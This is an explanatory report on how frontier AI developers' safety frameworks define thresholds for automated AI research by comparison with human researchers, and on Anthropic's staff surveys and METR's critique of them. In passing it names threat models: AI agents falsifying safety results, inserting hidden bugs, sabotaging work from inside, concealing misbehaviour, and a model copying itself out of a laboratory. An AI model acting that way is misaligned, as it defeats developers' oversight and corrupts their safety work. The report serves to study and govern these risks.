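# Which human researcher should AI research automation thresholds be judged against?

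## Why thresholds for automated AI research name a human researcher

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model capabilities would call for which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

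A framework depends on its thresholds, which are described levels of capability or effect that trigger duties when a model reaches them. These duties usually include limits on release and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run). OpenAI, for example, will not release a model that reaches its "High" tier until safeguards are in place, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its higher tier, "Critical".

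Thresholds commonly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research. The last looks odd beside the other two because AI research is the everyday work of AI companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide that work into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (mostly writing code and assembling data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over any part of this work, to any degree.

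One worry about automating much of AI research is that AI systems could find improvements that make better AI systems, which find further improvements, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Safety research may not speed up to match. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour, and that governments take years to respond to a new technology however quickly it moves. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this "adaptation lag" in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*.

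The other worry is that human oversight will weaken. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments for people to check, while those people lose their hands-on knowledge of the systems, or lose their jobs. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with goals their developers did not intend could then falsify safety experiment results or slip bugs into code without anyone noticing.

It is uncertain how bad this will get. Shortages of computing power could limit the acceleration, and Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave logs of their work that are easier to audit than anything a human researcher leaves. But a developer that takes the risk seriously still has to say when its safeguards will apply, and nobody can directly measure whether research has become "too fast to oversee". Benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. A job is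 easier to grasp, because people at a laboratory know roughly what a new hire, an experienced engineer or a team can do. Several frameworks define their thresholds by reference to one of these.

### Uplift and replacement

A threshold can refer to a human researcher to describe either uplift or replacement. Uplift is how much AI increases people's output or speed. Replacement is AI doing a person's whole job without them.

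In March 2026, Anthropic measured uplift by polling 130 employees on its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced on the same sort of projects without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate such gains.

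Anthropic asked about replacement in a different survey. Early in 2026, it asked 16 of its staff whether another model, Claude Opus 4.6, could become a "drop-in" substitute for an entry-level researcher (an L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic relied on the answers when it argued that the risk from automated research was very low.

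METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the argument for that conclusion inadequate. One of its objections shows why automating research should be distinguished from speeding it up. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while humans still chose the direction of research, automation would be incomplete, but progress could still speed up enormously. AI could also replace a researcher without speeding up progress much. A model that did one junior's job at a junior's pace and price would have this effect, at least until the developer ran thousands of copies.

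Some definitions measure the uplift from AI in terms of people replaced. Clymer and colleagues say that AI has automated most of a laboratory's research and engineering once the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers.

Making researchers more productive also does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. If everyone writes code twice as fast but waits just as long for computing time, the models do not improve twice as fast. Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold in April 2026 to clarify that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, because readers could not tell whether it meant that or staff productivity.

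### Four things to settle

Any threshold that uses a human standard has to specify which person, on which tasks, with or without AI tools, and relative to which year. Whoever applies the threshold has to decide whatever the text doesn't specify.

The choice of researcher matters because the gap between AI and humans depends on how skilled the humans are. Chan and colleagues ask anyone publishing such comparisons to state the skill level of the people in them. Even with the same group of researchers, the result can depend on whether AI is compared with their good decisions or their bad ones. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged that Mythos Preview had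 the better idea 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time.

The choice of tasks makes at least as much difference. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. Yet the company reported large gaps between Claude and people in deciding what to work on. If a threshold names a researcher but the developer tests only tasks like speeding up code, the tests cover only part of that researcher's job.

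The standard also depends on whether the researcher uses AI tools, and almost no one at a frontier laboratory now works without them. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, though Anthropic says that lines of code overstate the real gain. If the standard is a researcher with the usual AI assistance, it rises with every model release. Using a researcher without AI avoids this, but the developer then has to find someone who still works that way or guess how such a person would perform.

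Tying the baseline to a year is partly a way to account for AI speeding up the researchers used for comparison. OpenAI's threshold for AI research uses what its researchers could do in 2024, and its biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with staff whom the previous model had already sped up, so each gain would look modest and nobody would add them up.

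### From running an experiment to choosing one

The people named in thresholds differ mainly in how much they decide for themselves. Anthropic says its staff decide more as their careers progress. New staff get a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

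An entry-level researcher mostly works in the first of these modes. Someone gives them an experiment, and they write the code, launch the runs, check that nothing broke and report the numbers. This takes some judgement, though mainly about details.

A mid-career research engineer gets less instruction. One Anthropic job advertisement, for a team that studies how computing power turns into capability, describes someone who leads small research projects independently and designs, runs and analyses the experiments. The engineering can be just as demanding. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes a job making the company's largest models train reliably and efficiently, which is much harder than getting a small experiment to run.

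The senior staff who contribute most to a developer's progress also spend their time deciding what others should work on, and a poor choice can waste months of other people's work. In its job posting *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, Anthropic offers $340,000 to $425,000 for someone with eight or more years of machine learning research experience who is comfortable triaging research ideas and finding the bottlenecks that hold back a whole programme. Another posting, quoted in *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025), lists the ability to pursue a research agenda, "including choosing impactful research problems".

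An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows which of these kinds of work AI could do at the time. The company gave Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, which is more than most entry-level researchers do. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models.

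Human researchers differ in type of role as well as seniority. A research scientist, in the usual sense, originates methods and questions, and typically has a PhD and a list of publications. A research engineer turns ideas into running code, sets up large training runs and builds the tools that everyone else uses, and often has no PhD. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, a position paper that draws on public job descriptions and companies' accounts of themselves, Piskala (2026) argues that this distinction has mostly disappeared at the leading laboratories. OpenAI expects its research engineers to advance core research. Anthropic gives all its technical staff one title, "Member of Technical Staff", and engineers are often first authors on its papers. Job advertisements are weak evidence of how people spend their time, but the choice of "engineer" or "researcher" in a threshold still does not by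 itself establish how much research judgement that person has.

### Why biology thresholds name novices

Thresholds for biological weapons also name people, often beginners. OpenAI's "High" level concerns help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. These thresholds name beginners because few people know how to make a biological weapon, and each additional person who could make one adds to the chance that somebody will. Helping an expert make a known agent they could make anyway raises that chance less.

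Thresholds for new weapons do mention experts. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its novel-weapons threshold to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

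If novices are the concern, the natural test is to measure how much AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, so AI gave no significant advantage.

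This result is weaker than it sounds, because so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. A pooled estimate made after the fact put the AI group's success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the control group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Although the models are now well over a year old, the trial tested the right people for the question.

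Novices would be the wrong comparison for AI research, or at least a less important one. An amateur who learns to train a small model with Claude's help does not bring the next frontier model any closer. The pace of frontier research depends on people who are already experts, and a finding about beginners may not carry over to them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next, while novices may not, and that this may be why AI has helped trained scientists more in other studies. Their trial included no experts, so this remains a hypothesis.

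Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that has been stolen, or has copied itself out of the laboratory, and can keep improving with help from only "a handful of people with generic technical skills". In that case, as in biology, the number of people who could misuse the model matters. But most thresholds for AI research concern what happens inside the developer, where the staff range from recent hires to the people who set the direction. Which of them should be the standard, and how much does the choice change when the threshold counts as crossed?

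## The researcher each developer's framework names

Anthropic first set its threshold by comparison with a junior researcher and now uses its entire research staff. OpenAI uses a mid-career engineer, Google DeepMind uses a team, and some developers don't name a researcher. Developers' plans for when a model crosses the threshold also differ widely. OpenAI would halt development at its highest threshold level, while Anthropic would mostly pursue safety projects, some of which it has already started.

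### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research, but it had one for autonomous replication, meaning a model copying itself onto other computers and keeping itself running there. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had considered, did not justify stricter safeguards, so it demoted replication to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It then added a threshold for AI research, because AI might advance too quickly for the company to evaluate.

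Under Anthropic (2024), a model would cross the new threshold if it could "fully automate" the job of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company. It would also cross if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which means growth in the computing power developers use for training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

In either case Anthropic would have to meet at least its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the model's weights from theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not by a government that targets Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected to need protection against governments too, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". It also expected to need an "affirmative case", a written argument about the risk that its models would pursue goals Anthropic had not intended.

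For each notably more capable model, Anthropic had to show that the model fell well short of the threshold, or else act as though it had crossed. At first there was an easy way to show this, because a model that could not manage a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours could be assumed unable to replace a junior researcher.

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two. "AI R&D-4" covered automating the entry-level researcher and required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. "AI R&D-5" covered dramatic acceleration and required at least ASL-4 security, the standard meant to keep governments out. Anthropic expected AI R&D-5 to need an affirmative case too, but did not yet require one.

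Anthropic also quantified dramatic acceleration. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed about 3, though this last figure was an informal guess. Multiplying the three gives growth of about 35-fold a year, or about 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it produced that much growth in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

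Anthropic gave no such explanation of the entry-level researcher. In the appendix meant to define the thresholds in detail, it only repeated the sentence about automating that researcher's work.

### Did the split weaken the entry-level test?

The split left the minimum security for automating a junior researcher at level 3, although the name AI R&D-4 invites the complaint that the entry-level test moved to a later level. Anthropic did drop its expectation of stronger security for that test. In 2024 it expected that crossing the threshold either way would call for protection against governments, but from March 2025 it required this only for dramatic acceleration. But it now promised an affirmative case for AI R&D-4, where before it had only expected to need one.

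In its notes on the revision, Anthropic described the changes as minor and clarifying, and gave no separate reason for the weaker expectation. It came closer to giving one in May 2025, when it explained why its ASL-3 standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It wrote that the dangers at AI R&D-4 generally do not depend on anyone stealing the model, because they come from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside. If that is right, keeping governments away from the weights does little about the main danger at that stage, and the affirmative case is the safeguard that addresses it.

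This answer is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic expected to need the stronger security. So the complaint is half right, because Anthropic removed the most expensive requirement attached to the test but did not postpone the test itself.

By early 2026 the test had become very hard to apply. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this left the company relying mainly on its survey of 16 staff. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

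On the same day, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. The report covered much of what Anthropic would have had to write if the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic was therefore already meeting the threshold's main requirement without having to conclude that its model could replace a junior colleague. This made a wrong decision about the threshold less harmful, but it also left the threshold with little effect.

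### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the comparison to an entry-level researcher. The threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concerns AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate "the work of large, top-tier teams of human researchers". It covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research.

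Although the definition mentioned the team, the test did not require Anthropic to compare the model with a team or any person. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed once it determined that, with the model's help, one year could bring as much progress as two years had brought between 2018 and 2024.

Anthropic also changed the burden of proof. Earlier versions required it to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under the current version, a model is past the threshold when Anthropic determines that it is. The two rules give opposite results when the evidence is unclear, as it increasingly is.

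Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if one developer pauses for safety while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This explains why Anthropic changed what happens when a threshold is reached, but not why it replaced the junior researcher with top-tier teams. Anthropic also wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold with lighter duties, though it was evidently not easy to measure.

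In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* that the test refers to the pace of AI progress, not staff productivity, and added a second way to cross the threshold. A model also crosses if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The original way is still a doubling of the rate of progress, but the baseline is now the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research, rather than the rate from 2018 to 2024.

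Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because a test that mentions the whole research staff can give a different result from one that mentions only a rate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the sentence about the research staff but narrowed the other route by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If a shortage of computing power halved the pace of progress and AI assistance then restored it, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI. That could meet the April wording but would fail the July wording.

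Anthropic's reason was that progress at a constant overall rate might well stay constant if other factors kept slowing it as much as AI sped it up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI improving AI at a growing pace, and it admitted that this had been hard to pin down. A second edit also makes the threshold harder to cross. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely.

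The July wording was still the latest in November 2026, when METR's Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met the part about acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. The part about replacing staff has caused less argument so far. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

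### What crossing Anthropic's threshold now does

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Versions up to 2.2 kept that commitment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's framework has had two lists. One sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do when AI can automate research. A developer should argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could do serious harm by using or stealing the model. It should show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about the fourth of the five levels that RAND, a research organisation,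 has defined for protecting model weights. It also says it cannot commit to following this list unilaterally.

The other list contains Anthropic's own plans:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble
- regular assessments of its models' behaviour, and testing of its own safeguards
- Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews

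Anthropic took some of these measures without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and it has published Risk Reports about models that it judged had not crossed the threshold.

Crossing the threshold still has a few definite effects, because a model over it counts as "highly capable". Version 3.0 requires a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out a significant amount of information. Anthropic also promises that if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so in a close race, crossing the threshold does not by itself stop development or deployment.

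Anthropic's policy now addresses concerns about sabotage, which AI R&D-4 had covered, separately and without a human standard. This part of the policy applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. That ability is hard to test, but a developer can see how much it relies on its models and what they have access to without first defining a junior researcher. The change seems to deserve more attention than it gets, since it keeps the most useful duty of the old threshold and drops the part that nobody could measure.

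### OpenAI's mid-career engineer

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, named no researcher and instead defined the levels of its "Model Autonomy" category by tasks. At the "High" level, a model could do open-ended machine learning work on a production codebase, enough to make up part of a significant research project. At "Critical", it could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to get the same result with half the computing power.

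In April 2025 OpenAI split this category, giving AI self-improvement its own category in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), separate from a model's ability to work alone for long periods or to copy itself. OpenAI reasoned that a fast, hard-to-track rise in AI capabilities was a distinct danger that needed different tests.

A model now reaches High in this category if it has an impact "equivalent" to every researcher at OpenAI getting an assistant who is a "highly performant mid-career research engineer". The comparison is with what the same researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI therefore uses the engineer to measure how much a model helps. A model can reach High without being able to do the engineer's job, provided that it helps researchers as much as the engineer would. A model that could do the job might still fall short if it were too slow or too expensive for every researcher to use.

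OpenAI regards High as an early milestone, a hint that self-improvement may be starting to speed up. It wants large investments in safety research, operations and security to be well advanced by then. The only safeguard it lists for the level is a set of security controls, which is less than it asks for at High in other categories. A model that reaches High in biology also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI does suggest, in a part of the framework on long autonomous tasks, that a model at High in any category should have a report on safeguards against misalignment.

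OpenAI's Critical threshold has two indicators. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it would appear before the effects did. The other, a lagging indicator, is met if a model brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and if that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which puts the 2024 figure at about 20 weeks.

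OpenAI's Critical threshold has the strictest consequence in any of these frameworks, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But its lagging indicator would come very late. At four weeks per generation, waiting three months to see whether the pace holds would allow about three more improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3. Anthropic would count a doubling of the pace, if the other conditions held, while OpenAI waits for a fivefold speed-up. In practice, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on its leading indicator, which refers to a scientist without defining one.

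### Google DeepMind's team, and the developers that name nobody

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had no human standard in its first version, from May 2024. The lower level for machine learning research was a significant acceleration, such as a threefold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress. The higher level was full automation of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

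In version 2, from February 2025, a model reaches the higher level if it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers" at Google whose job is to make AI more capable, at a roughly comparable total cost. Version 3, from September 2025, kept this wording. A model reaches version 3's lower level if it has been used to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than historical rates. Version 3 no longer gives the threefold example, and nobody outside the company can tell what "substantially" means.

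A team is a demanding standard because it does things that no single member does. It divides up a problem, notices when one person's result contradicts another's, and drops unpromising lines of work. It also includes its leader. A model that matched each member on separate tasks might still fail to replace the group. With version 3, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews at these levels to large-scale use inside the company, as well as to public release. That makes sense because automated research can cause harm before anyone outside has access to the model.

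Other developers put less weight on a human standard in the frameworks they published in 2025. Amazon set its threshold at AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models. It did not specify how senior the researchers are, though their seniority hardly matters if AI automates everything. Microsoft placed AI research under advanced autonomy, a broader category, and described its levels partly by how much human work a model can do alone and how expert that work is. Meta and xAI named no researcher because their frameworks had no threshold for automated AI research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered misuse and loss of control.

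### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Person named | Uplift or replacement | Baseline | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replacement, or faster progress | None stated | At least ASL-3 security; stronger security and an affirmative case expected |
| Anthropic, March 2025, AI R&D-4 | Entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replacement | None stated | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
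| Anthropic, March 2025, AI R&D-5 | Nobody | Faster progress (double) | 2018 to 2024 | At least ASL-4 security; an affirmative case expected |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Large, top-tier research teams | Either, tested by pace (double) | 2018 to 2024 | External review of heavily redacted reports; delay if clearly in the lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers | Replacement at up to five times the cost, or faster progress (double) | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the pace expected without AI | Delay if clearly in the lead; other plans partly under way already |
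| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | Uplift | 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Superhuman research scientist | Replacement, or faster progress (fivefold) | 2024 for pace; none for the scientist | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, lower level | Nobody | Faster progress | "Historical rates" | Safety review before release or large internal use |
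| Google DeepMind, September 2025, higher level | Any Google team working on AI capabilities | Replacement at comparable cost | None stated | Safety review before release or large internal use |
| Amazon, 2025 | Human researchers, level unstated | Replacement | None stated | Safeguards before release |

### What the wording leaves undecided

"Entry-level" describes a position in a company, not a level of skill. Anthropic can choose among very strong applicants, so an entry-level researcher there may already have a doctorate and several published papers. In a less selective company's framework, the same term would describe a weaker researcher, and AI would reach the threshold earlier. Anthropic's own standard could also rise without a change to the policy if the company hired only experienced people for a year.

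AI also changes what junior researchers do. Suppose in 2024 a new hire mostly wrote code and ran experiments that someone else had specified. Once Claude does most of that, the company will give new hires other work, probably the parts Claude does badly. "The work of an entry-level researcher" then means whatever AI cannot yet do, and a model might never fully automate it. Defining the job as it was on a specific date would solve this problem. OpenAI did so for its researchers, but Anthropic never did for AI R&D-4.

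"Fully automate" needs a failure rate, and no developer gives one. Human juniors make mistakes and senior colleagues check their work, so it would be odd to expect a model to need no checking. But a model that needs much more checking than a junior has shifted work to senior staff rather than replaced anyone. "Remote-only" is more helpful because it limits the job to what someone can do through a computer, so a model does not fail merely for being unable to work in person.

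"Impact" and "equivalent" in OpenAI's wording are hard to apply because OpenAI does not say whether it would count its researchers' output or the progress of its models. If its researchers reported a fourfold rise in output, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, that would seem to be more help than one assistant could give. The model would then cross the threshold if OpenAI counted output, but might not if it counted progress.

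The word "every" also matters, because AI might greatly help the people who write code and do almost nothing for those who plan research. The average gain could then equal one good assistant per researcher, even though many researchers had received far less. The value of a human assistant also depends on who directs them. A strong researcher with ten untested ideas can keep an engineer busy for months, while a new hire with one assigned task cannot. "Mid-career" and "highly performant" narrow the choice of engineer a little, but OpenAI gives no years of experience or sample of tasks, and people at different laboratories could easily have different engineers in mind.

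The word "any" in Google DeepMind's wording is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model could cross the threshold by replacing the team with the most routine work. If it means every team, the model has to replace even the best one. Models might meet these two conditions years apart, or at least would have at the pace of progress of a few years ago.

Anthropic's "entire set" of researchers is a clearer standard, and a very demanding one. A model cannot substitute for the whole staff until it can do each person's work at least as well as they do. Anthropic does not specify senior researchers, but its strongest staff are in effect the standard. If a model could do everything except choose which problems to work on, the company could keep a few dozen people for that and stay below this part of the threshold indefinitely. Only the test of pace would detect such a case.

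Setting a baseline date is at best a partial remedy. Anthropic's current wording refers to the time before AI contributed significantly to research, so somebody has to decide when that time ended. Engineers have used AI to complete lines of code for years and handed over whole tasks only gradually. An earlier cut-off could leave out some of the fastest progress, making the threshold easier to reach. OpenAI's 2024 baseline avoids that decision, but its researchers were already using AI then, and fewer people each year will remember how they worked.

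Because so much is undecided, Anthropic has to rely on its own judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on each new model, described these assessments as "a function of vibes", in which Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought that most of the decisions were good, but disagreed with Anthropic's finding in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its threshold for automated research. More precise wording would at least show whether the two sides disagreed about the model or about what the threshold means, though it would not end such disputes.

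Anthropic has been more specific when writing about biology. Its 2025 threshold for state weapons programmes described AI helping a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" come close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. In footnotes to its current threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic explains that a team using the AI might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists the AI replaces might number in the hundreds, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. The footnotes to its threshold for AI research define the rate of progress in similar detail but do not describe the researchers.

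## Surveys asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic never described its entry-level researcher in writing, but it could ask people who work with entry-level researchers. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its staff survey was one of several tests. By February 2026, the survey was the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold, because the model had passed most of the other tests.

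### Why the task-based tests stopped helping

Anthropic chose tasks that any entry-level researcher should be able to do, so a model that failed them could not do that researcher's job, though a model that passed might still be unable to do it.

Anthropic built one set of tests from scaled-down versions of its own research projects. The designer judged that a model scoring below 0.6 was clearly not up to an entry-level job, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Another task was to speed up low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that runs a model and gives it tools), but only 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic took this gap as a sign that a better scaffold could get more out of the same model, so testing with the standard scaffold might understate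 what the model could soon do.

Opus 4.6 still had room to improve on a few tests. When writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the 90% Anthropic wanted. But an employer wouldn't decide whether to hire or replace someone based on a compiler task alone.

Anthropic argued that measuring AI's effects on research inside the company could be cheaper and more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. The argument has some merit, because a junior researcher's week includes vague requests, changes of plan and choices between urgent jobs. These are all hard to turn into an automatically scored test, but colleagues see how a person copes with them.

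The question was also easy to answer at first. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after seeing the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to place the model below the threshold. Such a model could not replace even a weak junior researcher, so it hardly mattered who answered the survey or how Anthropic worded it. By the next major model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was warning that the threshold was getting harder to rule out.

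### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff about Opus 4.6. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. It admitted that people who use a model less also know less about it.

Respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in L4 in their own area within three months, with modestly better scaffolding and tools. Eleven chose "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible with existing tools.

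Five respondents, nearly a third of the total, gave an answer implying that the model had crossed the threshold or soon would. Several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic messaged all five and reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the system card, and again in its February *Risk Report* (2026), that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

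This was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true but does not make the answer a "no". The correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, including four who did so only after Anthropic contacted them, and one person who gave no usable answer.

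Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against the model. It expected only that a model at the threshold would get many, across most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 might have fallen short of that, in which case Anthropic could have published the first count and used it to defend its verdict.

The written comments were more useful than the votes. Several respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and that it sometimes finished a junior's week-long task in under a day with some human help. But staff found that it lacked taste, missed consequences of its changes that no test covered, and struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived. Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold but in a "gray zone", and thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

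### METR's objections

In May 2026 METR published two versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR had seen the survey questions, and it objected most strongly to the range of answers offered. The lowest option was "below 50%", so all 16 respondents could have put the chance at 40% and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months is a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

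METR also doubted that staff could estimate such chances well, given what its own trials had found about developers' judgements of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that people could judge what better software could get out of a model they had hardly used, and the crucial question depended on that judgement. Some of the use that respondents described also involved versions before the final one.

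METR also listed the survey's framing as an issue, though a lesser one. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the company's shorthand for the safety level at stake. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities of a drop-in L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could tell which answer the company expected.

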